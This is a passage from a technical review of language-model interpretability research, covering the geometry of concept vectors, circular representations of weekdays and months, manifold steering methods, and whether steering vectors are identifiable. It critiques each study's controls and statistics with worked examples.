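They fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words and projected the held-out 30% onto it. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 on the scale described above, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The words in a category therefore share a direction. These held-out averages may be somewhat inflated, because "dogs" can be among the fitted words while "dog" is held out.

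Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference vector (child minus parent) was close to zero, as predicted. It was not close to zero without the whitening. Tests on verbs and on LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

They also calculated the effect of adding a vector of length 1 for a difference between two categories to the final activation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds over all word pairs.

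| Vector added | Change along that contrast | Contrast within a category | Change along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The off-target changes average almost zero, but they are not small for individual pairs. A change of 1.22 in the log odds of a reptile word against a mammal word multiplies the odds by 3.4. After whitening, any vector of length 1 changes the log odds between two randomly chosen words by an amount with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the plant-to-animal vector shifts the log odds between mammal and reptile words about as much as an arbitrary vector would.

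The intended changes need a baseline too, because Park and colleagues measured them on the same words they used to compute the vectors. In Gemma-2B, whitened vectors have 2,048 entries and an average squared length of 2,048. The change between two arbitrary groups of n nearly perpendicular words would be about √(2 × 2,048/n), which is 9.1 for groups of 50 and 2.9 for groups of 500. The held-out projections are better evidence for the same claim.

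### Arbitrary groups have the same shapes

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, reran the published code on five meaningless categories of around 100 words each. One category contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The same right angles and simplices appeared for these categories, and also for the animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors.

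Arithmetic explains the right angles. Suppose every word vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Let P be a set of n words, and let A be a subset of a words. The mean of P has the squared length n/n² = 1/n. In the dot product of the two means, each of the a shared words contributes 1/(na), so the total is also 1/n. Therefore

mean(P) · (mean(A) − mean(P)) = 1/n − 1/n = 0.

The critique illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. The mean vector for bleggs is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for lants is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is 1/3, which is also the squared length of the blegg vector, so the blegg vector is at right angles to the lant vector minus the blegg vector.

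Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another. But the cosine between two random vectors in that space is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, which is close enough to zero for the result to hold approximately.

For perpendicular words of equal length, the objection also applies in full to Park and colleagues' estimator, which does not use plain means. Every word in P has a dot product of 1/n with the mean m, so the set has no variance along m. Park and colleagues added a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance to make it invertible. With this correction, Σ⁻¹m points along m, and the estimator returns m itself.

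The simplices are even less informative. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of points almost never do. In an online reply to critics, Park argues that the contribution is giving the vectors lengths, and that the theory also predicts that each category's words cluster at a corner. He acknowledges that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

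The critics also object that words for joy spread around zero along the sadness vector, although joy and sadness are opposites. Park answers that this plot does not use a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine was 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy", so the categories were not at right angles, contrary to what the critics suggest. Joy and sadness can have a positive cosine despite being opposites because both are measured from the average word in the vocabulary, and compared with that word, both are emotions. Measuring them from the average emotion would test whether they are opposites among emotions.

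### Which controls answer the objection

The later version of the paper added several controls, and the arithmetic above predicts what each should give for arbitrary words. Let f be the share of the child's words that also belong to the parent's set. The cosine between the parent's mean and child minus parent is then

−(1 − f)/√(n/a + 1 − 2f).

| Control | f | Predicted cosine for arbitrary words |
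|---|---|---|
| Parent replaced by an unrelated category of equal size | 0 | −0.71 |
| Words shuffled, child still inside parent | 1 | 0 |
| Words shuffled, child and parent each a separate 70% sample, parent twice as large | 0.7 | −0.24 |
| The same, parent three times as large | 0.7 | −0.19 |

Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero with random parents, and took this as evidence that the right angles are not merely a by-product of a high-dimensional space. However, perpendicular vectors also give cosines far from zero in this test. If p and c are perpendicular and equally long, p and c − p are 135 degrees apart. The control therefore does not rule out high dimensionality as the explanation.

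Shuffled words did give right angles when the child's words were all in the parent's set, and Park concedes that set inclusion alone can produce them. He answers with the 70% samples. In these, the cosine for shuffled words moved to around −0.2, close to the prediction, while the cosine for real words stayed near zero, so only the real categories kept their nearly right angles.

They pass it because the words of a real category resemble each other. A mammal missing from the parent's sample still has the component that the sampled animals share, so leaving out individual words hardly matters. Inflected forms may also help, since the parent's sample can include "dogs" even if it lacks "dog".

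The right angle itself adds little to this. If subcategories divide up a category, the category's mean is the weighted average of their means, so its dot products with the differences must average to zero. The similarity between sibling subcategories is more informative. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the shared component doubles from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2) and the differences from it stay the same. Mammal, bird and fish become (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Animal is still at right angles to mammal minus animal, but the cosine between mammal and bird rises from 0 to 0.5.

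Park and colleagues also found that categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors, including siblings, whose word sets need not overlap. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not between parents and children. The similarity between siblings is the paper's best evidence that the unembedding vectors reflect WordNet's hierarchy, because set inclusion cannot produce it.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

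Related words tend to appear near each other in text, and this may be enough to explain the geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. They use the statistic

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

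where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. It is zero for unrelated words and never exceeds 2. In English Wikipedia, its average fell roughly exponentially with distance. The fitted curve gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.05 for three.

Embedding methods such as word2vec produce vectors whose dot products approximate M. As a simple case, take the words flower, tree, bird and fish, and let M be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.25 for a plant and an animal. The main directions of the resulting embedding are the eigenvectors of this table:

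| Direction (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | Nothing; all four words share it |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | Plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Flowers from trees |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Birds from fish |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this ordering holds in any tree where every branch divides in the same way, provided that M is positive and falls with distance. An embedding with too few dimensions for all the splits therefore keeps the broadest ones.

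They tested the prediction on 15-word trees drawn from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The predicted directions matched the actual ones better than after shuffling, both in embeddings built from Wikipedia counts and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. The Gemma-2B result did not depend on whitening, so whitening does not create all the structure.

They then ran Park and colleagues' 70% test on embeddings generated from the fitted curve. Parent vectors were again nearly at right angles to the child-minus-parent differences, with more scatter than in Gemma. These artificial vectors have no function in a language model, so passing the test is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy. But the curve takes WordNet distances as input, so the hierarchy was already in the input. Running the same test on the embeddings from raw Wikipedia counts would be more convincing.

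Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but is not driven by it. The evidence does not really separate the two, because a model trained to predict the next word has to learn which words go together. Their account also does not contradict the theory of category vectors, because Park and colleagues asked what shape the representations take if they exist, and said they were not trying to explain why they exist.

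Both accounts mostly concern the last layer and single words. In the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model, Nava and Wyart found a much weaker match, although they used isolated words as prompts and did not search for the best layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under the concept "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear transformation can predict a general concept's activation from the activation of a more specific concept. This relation is looser than a right angle because the transformation can rotate and stretch the vectors.

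### Twenty human values

In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, basic human values such as achievement, power, tradition and benevolence form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors for 20 values have the same arrangement in *Steering Geometry*.

They assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one value and an answer that is neutral about it. Each vector therefore contrasts a value with its absence, so all 20 may share a component for expressing any value. Subtracting the average of the 20 vectors removes this shared component. The researchers then compared the 190 cosines between pairs of vectors with those the circle predicts. Neighbours are 18 degrees apart and should have a cosine of 0.95, values five places apart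 should have a cosine of 0, and opposite values should have a cosine of −1.

The table shows the rank correlation between actual and predicted cosines in Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training to follow instructions. Not all the methods produce a simple vector, so the researchers compared them using the average change each method makes to the activations.

| Method | Source of the vector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
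|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Differences in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SAS | Differences in sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| SphericalSteer | Differences, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Differences, applied in many small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| OPT | Optimised for the output | 0.11 | 0.06 |
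| COLD-Steer | Optimised for the output | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| BiPO | Optimised for the output | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Vectors from differences in activations matched the theory better than raw activations did, at least in the base model, so the subtraction seems to isolate something about values. The correlation of 0.51 has a reported p-value below 10⁻¹³, but this treats the 190 cosines as independent when they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values around the circle many times would give a fairer test.

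A correlation of this size is also weak evidence for a circle. Suppose the 20 values formed four separate groups of five neighbours, with a cosine of 1 inside a group and 0 between groups. That arrangement has no circular order, yet its ordinary correlation with the predicted cosines would be 0.62, higher than SAS's 0.51 on the same measure. Distinguishing a circle from clusters would require checking whether the order still holds among values from different groups.

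Abootorabi and colleagues found that the optimised vectors steered about as well as the others, and infer that many of them rely on shortcuts without preserving meaning. A less dramatic explanation is that optimisation can leave large components in directions that hardly affect the output. If these components made up nine-tenths of each vector's squared length and were unrelated between vectors, a cosine of 0.5 between the remaining parts would shrink to 0.05 between the whole vectors. Comparing the vectors by their effects on the output would test this.

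The match with Schwartz's circle may come from the example texts. Arguments for power and arguments for achievement presumably share vocabulary and topics, as related nouns do, and some examples are labelled with more than one value. Abootorabi and colleagues recomputed the vectors from single-label examples and from paraphrases, which controls for shared examples and exact wording but not for shared topics. Schwartz's theory also describes what motivates people, whereas these vectors describe how answers that express a value differ from neutral ones. A match can therefore show that the model has learned which values people argue for in similar ways, but not that it holds any of those values.

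The behavioural test is closer to the theory's claim that some values support each other and others conflict. When the researchers steered towards one value with the methods that best matched the circle, the model also became more accurate on compatible values and less accurate on opposing ones. These are off-target effects for someone who wants to change a single value, and the circle gives some idea of which other values to check.

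## Concepts whose values lie on a curve

When the values of a concept form a circle, the direction from one value to the next changes at each step, so no single vector can represent "one step further". The standard example is the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Schwartz proposed that human values also form a circle.

### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days lie in order on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Each later step has the same length but is rotated another 51 degrees, and the seventh leads back to Monday. The seven steps sum to zero, so averaging them to get a vector for "the next day" gives the zero vector. Using the Monday-to-Tuesday step for every day also fails. Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest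 to Thursday instead of Saturday.

Adding Thursday minus Monday to Monday gives exactly Thursday, but adding only part of that difference gives a point off the circle. Thursday is 154 degrees from Monday, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos 77° = 0.22 from the centre of the unit circle. This midpoint is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, nearly as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

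To see how this affects the output, suppose each day's score is 5 times the dot product of its position and the activation, and all other words together have a constant score of 2.5.

| Activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday to Sunday | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Halfway to Thursday, straight | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
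| Halfway to Thursday, along the circle | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Near the centre of the circle, every day of the week has a low score, and the model outputs unrelated words instead. Along the circle, its output stays on the two days in between.

### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without searching specifically for weekdays. They trained or reused sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, and tested whether each group could be split into simpler parts. A group can be split if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if they are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, because its first coordinate limits the second to two possible values.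 Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining resistance to both kinds of split.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions, so a circle in the activations doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

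For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

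A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it. Engels and colleagues accept that it is "linear" in that sense and reject only the idea that every concept has a single direction.

### Why word statistics produce curves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circles to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. This relative frequency should therefore be about the same for January and March as for June and August.

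The argument uses the co-occurrence statistic M from the previous section. As an example, take the four seasons and let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The eigenvectors of the table are:

| Direction (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | Nothing; all four share it |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | Winter from summer |
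| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | Spring from autumn |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | Winter and summer from the other two |

The seasons' entries in the two middle rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie in order on a circle. Starting the year in a different season leaves the table unchanged, so neither direction can matter more than the other, and the two eigenvalues are equal.

With more values, the coordinates are pairs of waves. If x is a word's position on the cycle, running from −1 to 1, the nth pair is aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx). When M falls exponentially with distance at a scale σ, aₙ² is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²). For σ = 1, the first pair has 3.7 times the variance of the second. The first pair traces the circle, and the faster waves add ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched those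 in word embeddings built from Wikipedia and in the activations of a language model.

The months don't have to appear together to form a circle. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry linking two months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They left out May, presumably because it is also a verb. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" supply the missing information. Number words, which have no season, could not restore the circle.

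In the earlier account by Korchinski and colleagues, the same kind of statistic produced parallel differences for attributes with two values, such as gender. Straight and curved arrangements can therefore have the same origin, with the shape depending on whether the attribute has two values or a range of positions. The proofs cover word embeddings, which ignore context. Karkada and colleagues note that in a language model, the arrangement of months becomes more circular over the layers when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Their theory doesn't explain this change.

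### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve improves steering. A manifold, in this setting, is a smooth curve or surface on which a concept's values lie. The procedure for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B was as follows:

1. Ask questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activations at layer 28 of 32.
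2. Reduce each activation to its first 64 principal components.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point, or centroid, per day.
4. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven centroids in calendar order. Each point on the curve then has a coordinate u that says how far round it lies.
5. Do the same for the output. Take the probabilities of the seven days and of all other words together, average them by answer, take square roots and fit a second curve. Distances there are Hellinger distances, √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).
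6. To steer from one day to another, choose 50 points between the two centroids, either on the straight line or at even steps of u along the curve. Put each point in place of the model's activation and record the output, averaged over 16 prompts.

They repeated this for months of the year, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The second and third columns of the table show how well distances between centroids, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two columns show how far the steered outputs strayed from the output curve. At each point, the deviation is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on the curve.

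| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight paths, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of these paths, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any value of the concept, as in the worked example. The jumps need a further explanation, because in that example Tuesday and Wednesday were still the most likely days at the midpoint.

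The correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers drew both curves through the values in their known order. If neighbouring values are about equally far apart on each curve, the distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so any two such curves would correlate almost perfectly, whatever their shapes. The comparison also favours curves because the output distances are themselves measured along a curve. The straight Hellinger distance between two distributions that don't overlap is always 1, its maximum, so by that measure the outputs for ages 20 and 80 may be no further apart than those for 20 and 40.

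The interventions are better evidence, but part of their success also follows from how the path is constructed. The curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A broken line joining the centroids would pass through the same points. It would also stay close to the curve: if the days were evenly spaced on a unit circle, the line would never come closer than 0.90 to the centre, and with twelve months the figure would be 0.97. Comparing the spline with a broken line would show how much the smooth curve adds to visiting the values in order.

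A test in the other direction doesn't have this weakness. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched numerically for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths explained 77% of the variation in the curved path for weekdays, compared with 42% for the straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the match was only partial.

They also gave the model long random walks on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares were arbitrary words, and the model learned the grid from the prompt alone. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's two coordinates changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid and barely changed it along the other. Moving in a straight line again made the predicted position jump.

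All these experiments replaced activations. Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector and keeps the rest of the activation, including what it holds about the rest of the text. One can follow a curve by addition if the vector depends on where the activation already is. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives the formula. If e(x) reads the position of activation x on the concept's curve and γ(z) is the point at position z, then moving by α means adding

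γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

For a straight line γ(z) = c + zw, the vector that shifts the concept's value by α is αw for every activation x, which is ordinary steering. On the weekday circle, the vector that moves the value forward one day is Tuesday minus Monday when the activation is at Monday, and Saturday minus Friday when it is at Friday. Steering along a curve therefore requires the program to read the current value correctly first.

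### What lies between two days

A curve through the points for the seven days of the week also passes through points between them, and Engels and colleagues found a hint that these have meaning too. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

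They mostly used Llama 3.1 8B and steered by adding the target point on the curve minus the centroid of the current day. At layer 28, close to the output, moving round the circle changed the output smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. At layer 2, the same movement had little effect near each day and a large one between days, so the output changed in steps. Small disturbances also had the least effect at the seven days and along lines running outwards from the centre through them, which are the spokes of the title.

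Clock times shifted the activations round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict the hour of a train, moving the activations halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long move along a time-of-day direction outside the circle changed it by 1 to 2 hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations along one day's radius towards the centre, not round the circle towards the other day.

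This weakens the case for steering to points between weekdays, but not for steering from one weekday to another. Gupta and colleagues also took thousands of web passages ending in a weekday and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together and left their arrangement intact. The difference between Monday and Thursday is therefore much the same in every context, as steering with a mean difference requires.

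Weekdays may be a poor test of continuity, since ordinary language has nothing between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also found that the scores of weekday words account for much of the stepwise pattern, though some of it remained without those scores.

### Beliefs about a normal distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested steering to intermediate values of a continuous concept, the mean of a distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number resembled the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations lay on a curve.

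Probes showed that the direction from one mean to the next changes along the curve. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but lost accuracy on pairs further along the curve.

The researchers then computed the mean difference from 300 to 700 at the last layer and added half of it to activations at 300. The output should have had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. When the mean reached 500, the standard deviation was much higher than 100. Steering along a spline through the averages instead kept the standard deviation close to 100. The off-target effect here is a change in the model's certainty, which a test of the mean alone would miss.

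The softmax may explain this, because it can make a straight path fail when the distributions at the two ends have small imperfections in their tails. Ignoring the rescaling before the last step, an activation halfway between two others gives each number a probability proportional to √(p₃₀₀ p₇₀₀), where p₃₀₀ and p₇₀₀ are its probabilities at the two ends. If both ends are exact normal distributions with standard deviation 100, the halfway output is exactly normal with mean 500 and the same standard deviation, so the straight path would be perfect. But suppose the model spreads 5% of its probability at each end evenly over all thousand numbers. The distributions at the ends then have standard deviations of about 125, while the halfway output has one of about 225, because numbers near 300 are very likely at one end and no longer almost impossible at the other, and the same is true of numbers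 near 700.

Even without steering, the model's predictions became much wider when the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to settle. The spline is the right path for someone who wants a confident prediction of 500, but the model itself doesn't follow it when the evidence changes.

Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only numerical settings. Most of them also worked on the manifold steering study, so the two studies don't count as independent support.

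### Curveball steering and behaviours

Unlike days, ages and means, behaviours such as seeking power have no order that the researcher knows in advance, and Wurgaft and colleagues list them as untested. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) claim that these behaviours also lie on curved surfaces.

Their evidence for curvature is the ratio of the distance along the surface to the straight-line distance. On the unit circle, this ratio is 2.69/1.95 = 1.38 for Monday and Thursday, and 1.03 for neighbouring days. They found many ratios far from 1 for four behaviours and took this as a refutation of linearity. But their two distances have different units. They train autoencoders that compress activations into a few numbers, then measure the distance along the surface in units of the original activations and the straight-line distance in units of the compressed numbers. Halving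 all the compressed numbers and adjusting the decoder to match would double the ratio even on a flat surface. Unless the scales are matched first, a ratio other than 1 doesn't establish curvature.

The steering method, which doesn't depend on that ratio, uses kernel principal component analysis. This finds the main directions of variation in the data after adding products of coordinates. For example, an activation (a, b) becomes a list that also includes a², ab and b². A straight line in this larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one. The method computes a mean difference in the larger space, moves the current activation along it and approximately converts the result back. It then restores the part of the activation that the conversion lost. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on the starting point.

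Raval and colleagues compared this with a straight mean difference in two small models. For behaviours, the table gives the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question. For tones, it gives the rise in a language-model judge's score out of 100.

| Target | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
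|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better in seven of the eight behaviour comparisons but in only three of the eight tone comparisons, with one tie. That falls short of the "consistent" advantage the paper claims. The tone results come from freely written answers, while the behaviour results come from two-choice questions, where answer letters can distort the effect, as Tan and colleagues found. These scores also don't measure side effects, so a method could score higher simply by disturbing the model more.

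A further experiment suggests another explanation for the gains. Raval and colleagues sorted the activations without the behaviour into clusters and computed a separate difference for each. The directions of these differences were clearly different from that of the overall one. A curved surface would produce this pattern, but so would several distinct situations that share one label, each with its own straight difference. Giving each cluster its own vector would be simpler than Curveball and would help distinguish the two explanations.

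### When a straight difference is good enough

A straight difference between averages is enough when the text's current value is known, the target value has its own average, and the points in between don't matter, as when changing Monday to Thursday or French to German. It is also adequate for short moves along a gentle curve, and a long move can be split into steps through the averages of the intermediate values. A straight difference fails when the same vector must work from every starting value, or when half the vector should produce half the change.

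For a concept with an order, a researcher can test for curvature before steering:

1. Compute the average activation at each value, then the steps between neighbouring averages, and take the cosine between each step and the next. On a straight line it is 1. On a circle it is 0.62 for seven values and 0.87 for twelve. If the values are all equally far apart, with no order at all, it is −0.5.

2. Use different texts for the two steps. Otherwise they share the middle average, whose error enters one step with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. With pure noise, the cosine would also be about −0.5, and a straight line could look sharply bent.

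3. Measure how far an intermediate average lies from the straight line between its neighbours, relative to the line's length. For Tuesday, between Monday and Wednesday on the circle, the result is 0.38/1.56 = 0.24.

4. Add half of the difference between two values and compare the whole output distribution with the one the model gives naturally at the value in between. For ages 30 and 50, that means the output for 40, including its spread and the probability of words that aren't ages.

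The last test matters most for steering, because a bend that doesn't affect the later layers doesn't harm steering. If a behaviour has only two values, there is no middle value to check, but we can test whether the difference changes direction from one group of texts to another by applying the earlier agreement checks to each group separately.

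## Judging whether the vector is the model's own representation

If a steering vector changes the output as intended, later layers respond to it. But the unsteered model may represent the concept along another direction, because very different vectors can have the same effect.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose later layers read only the first number of a two-number activation. Adding (1, 0) changes the output exactly as adding (1, 5) does, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. Testing the output therefore can't show which vector the model uses.

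Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this argument in general form. For a small strength α, adding v changes the next-token scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. The vectors that J turns into zero form its null space. If v₀ is one of them, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

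so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. A null space with even one direction gives infinitely many such vectors, because v₀ can have any length. Testing more prompts doesn't help if J has the same null space for all of them.

Whether real models have such directions is an empirical question, because a vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large null space from the activations. They ran 200 prompts and counted the directions in which activations varied appreciably, finding 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

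These counts are weak evidence about J. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's directions would have shown no variation regardless of how the model works. Later layers may also respond to a direction in which the activations happened not to vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without variation are the same as the directions that don't affect later layers.

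The measurements behind FishBack, described earlier, are better evidence because they used derivatives of the model's output and showed that it responds mainly to a small share of the dimensions. Most directions therefore hardly affect the next token in a given context, though they may matter in other contexts or for later tokens.

### What the experiments compared

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim by steering. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed v as the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added either v or v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1 at the middle layer, and scored the answers with trait classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

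With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference (Cohen's d) was between 0.06 and 0.19 in every case, roughly what chance would produce if two sets of 100 answers had the same true average. With 50 random vectors, the average stayed below 0.2 in seven of ten cases and was 0.29 at its highest. A separate test on familiar prompts gave about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these higher values to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores should make Cohen's d smaller, since it divides by their spread.

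The small differences have two simpler explanations than a large null space. One is that v may have been much longer than the vector added to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report v's length. If it was 10, the cosine between v and the altered vector was 10/√101 ≈ 0.995, so the two were nearly identical. If it was 1, the cosine was 0.71. The other explanation is that the altered vector still contained all of v, whatever v's length, so the test can't show that a vector without v would have worked.

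The vector v may also not have changed the traits much. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3, but don't report an effect size for v compared with no steering. If the effect was small, almost any vector would look equivalent to v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison with principal components makes this more likely. For each trait and model, they also steered with the first principal component of the same activations. Its cosine with v ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between the results of the two methods never exceeded 0.26. This is consistent with the null-space argument, since two vectors can point in opposing directions and still share the part that affects the output. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath give no rule for choosing it. If the components had strong effects, choosing signs at random should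 have reversed about half of those effects.

Another test added a perpendicular vector, as long as v, on top of v and measured the next-token scores directly. This moved the scores 85–105% as far as v itself had in Qwen and 54–84% as far in Llama, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

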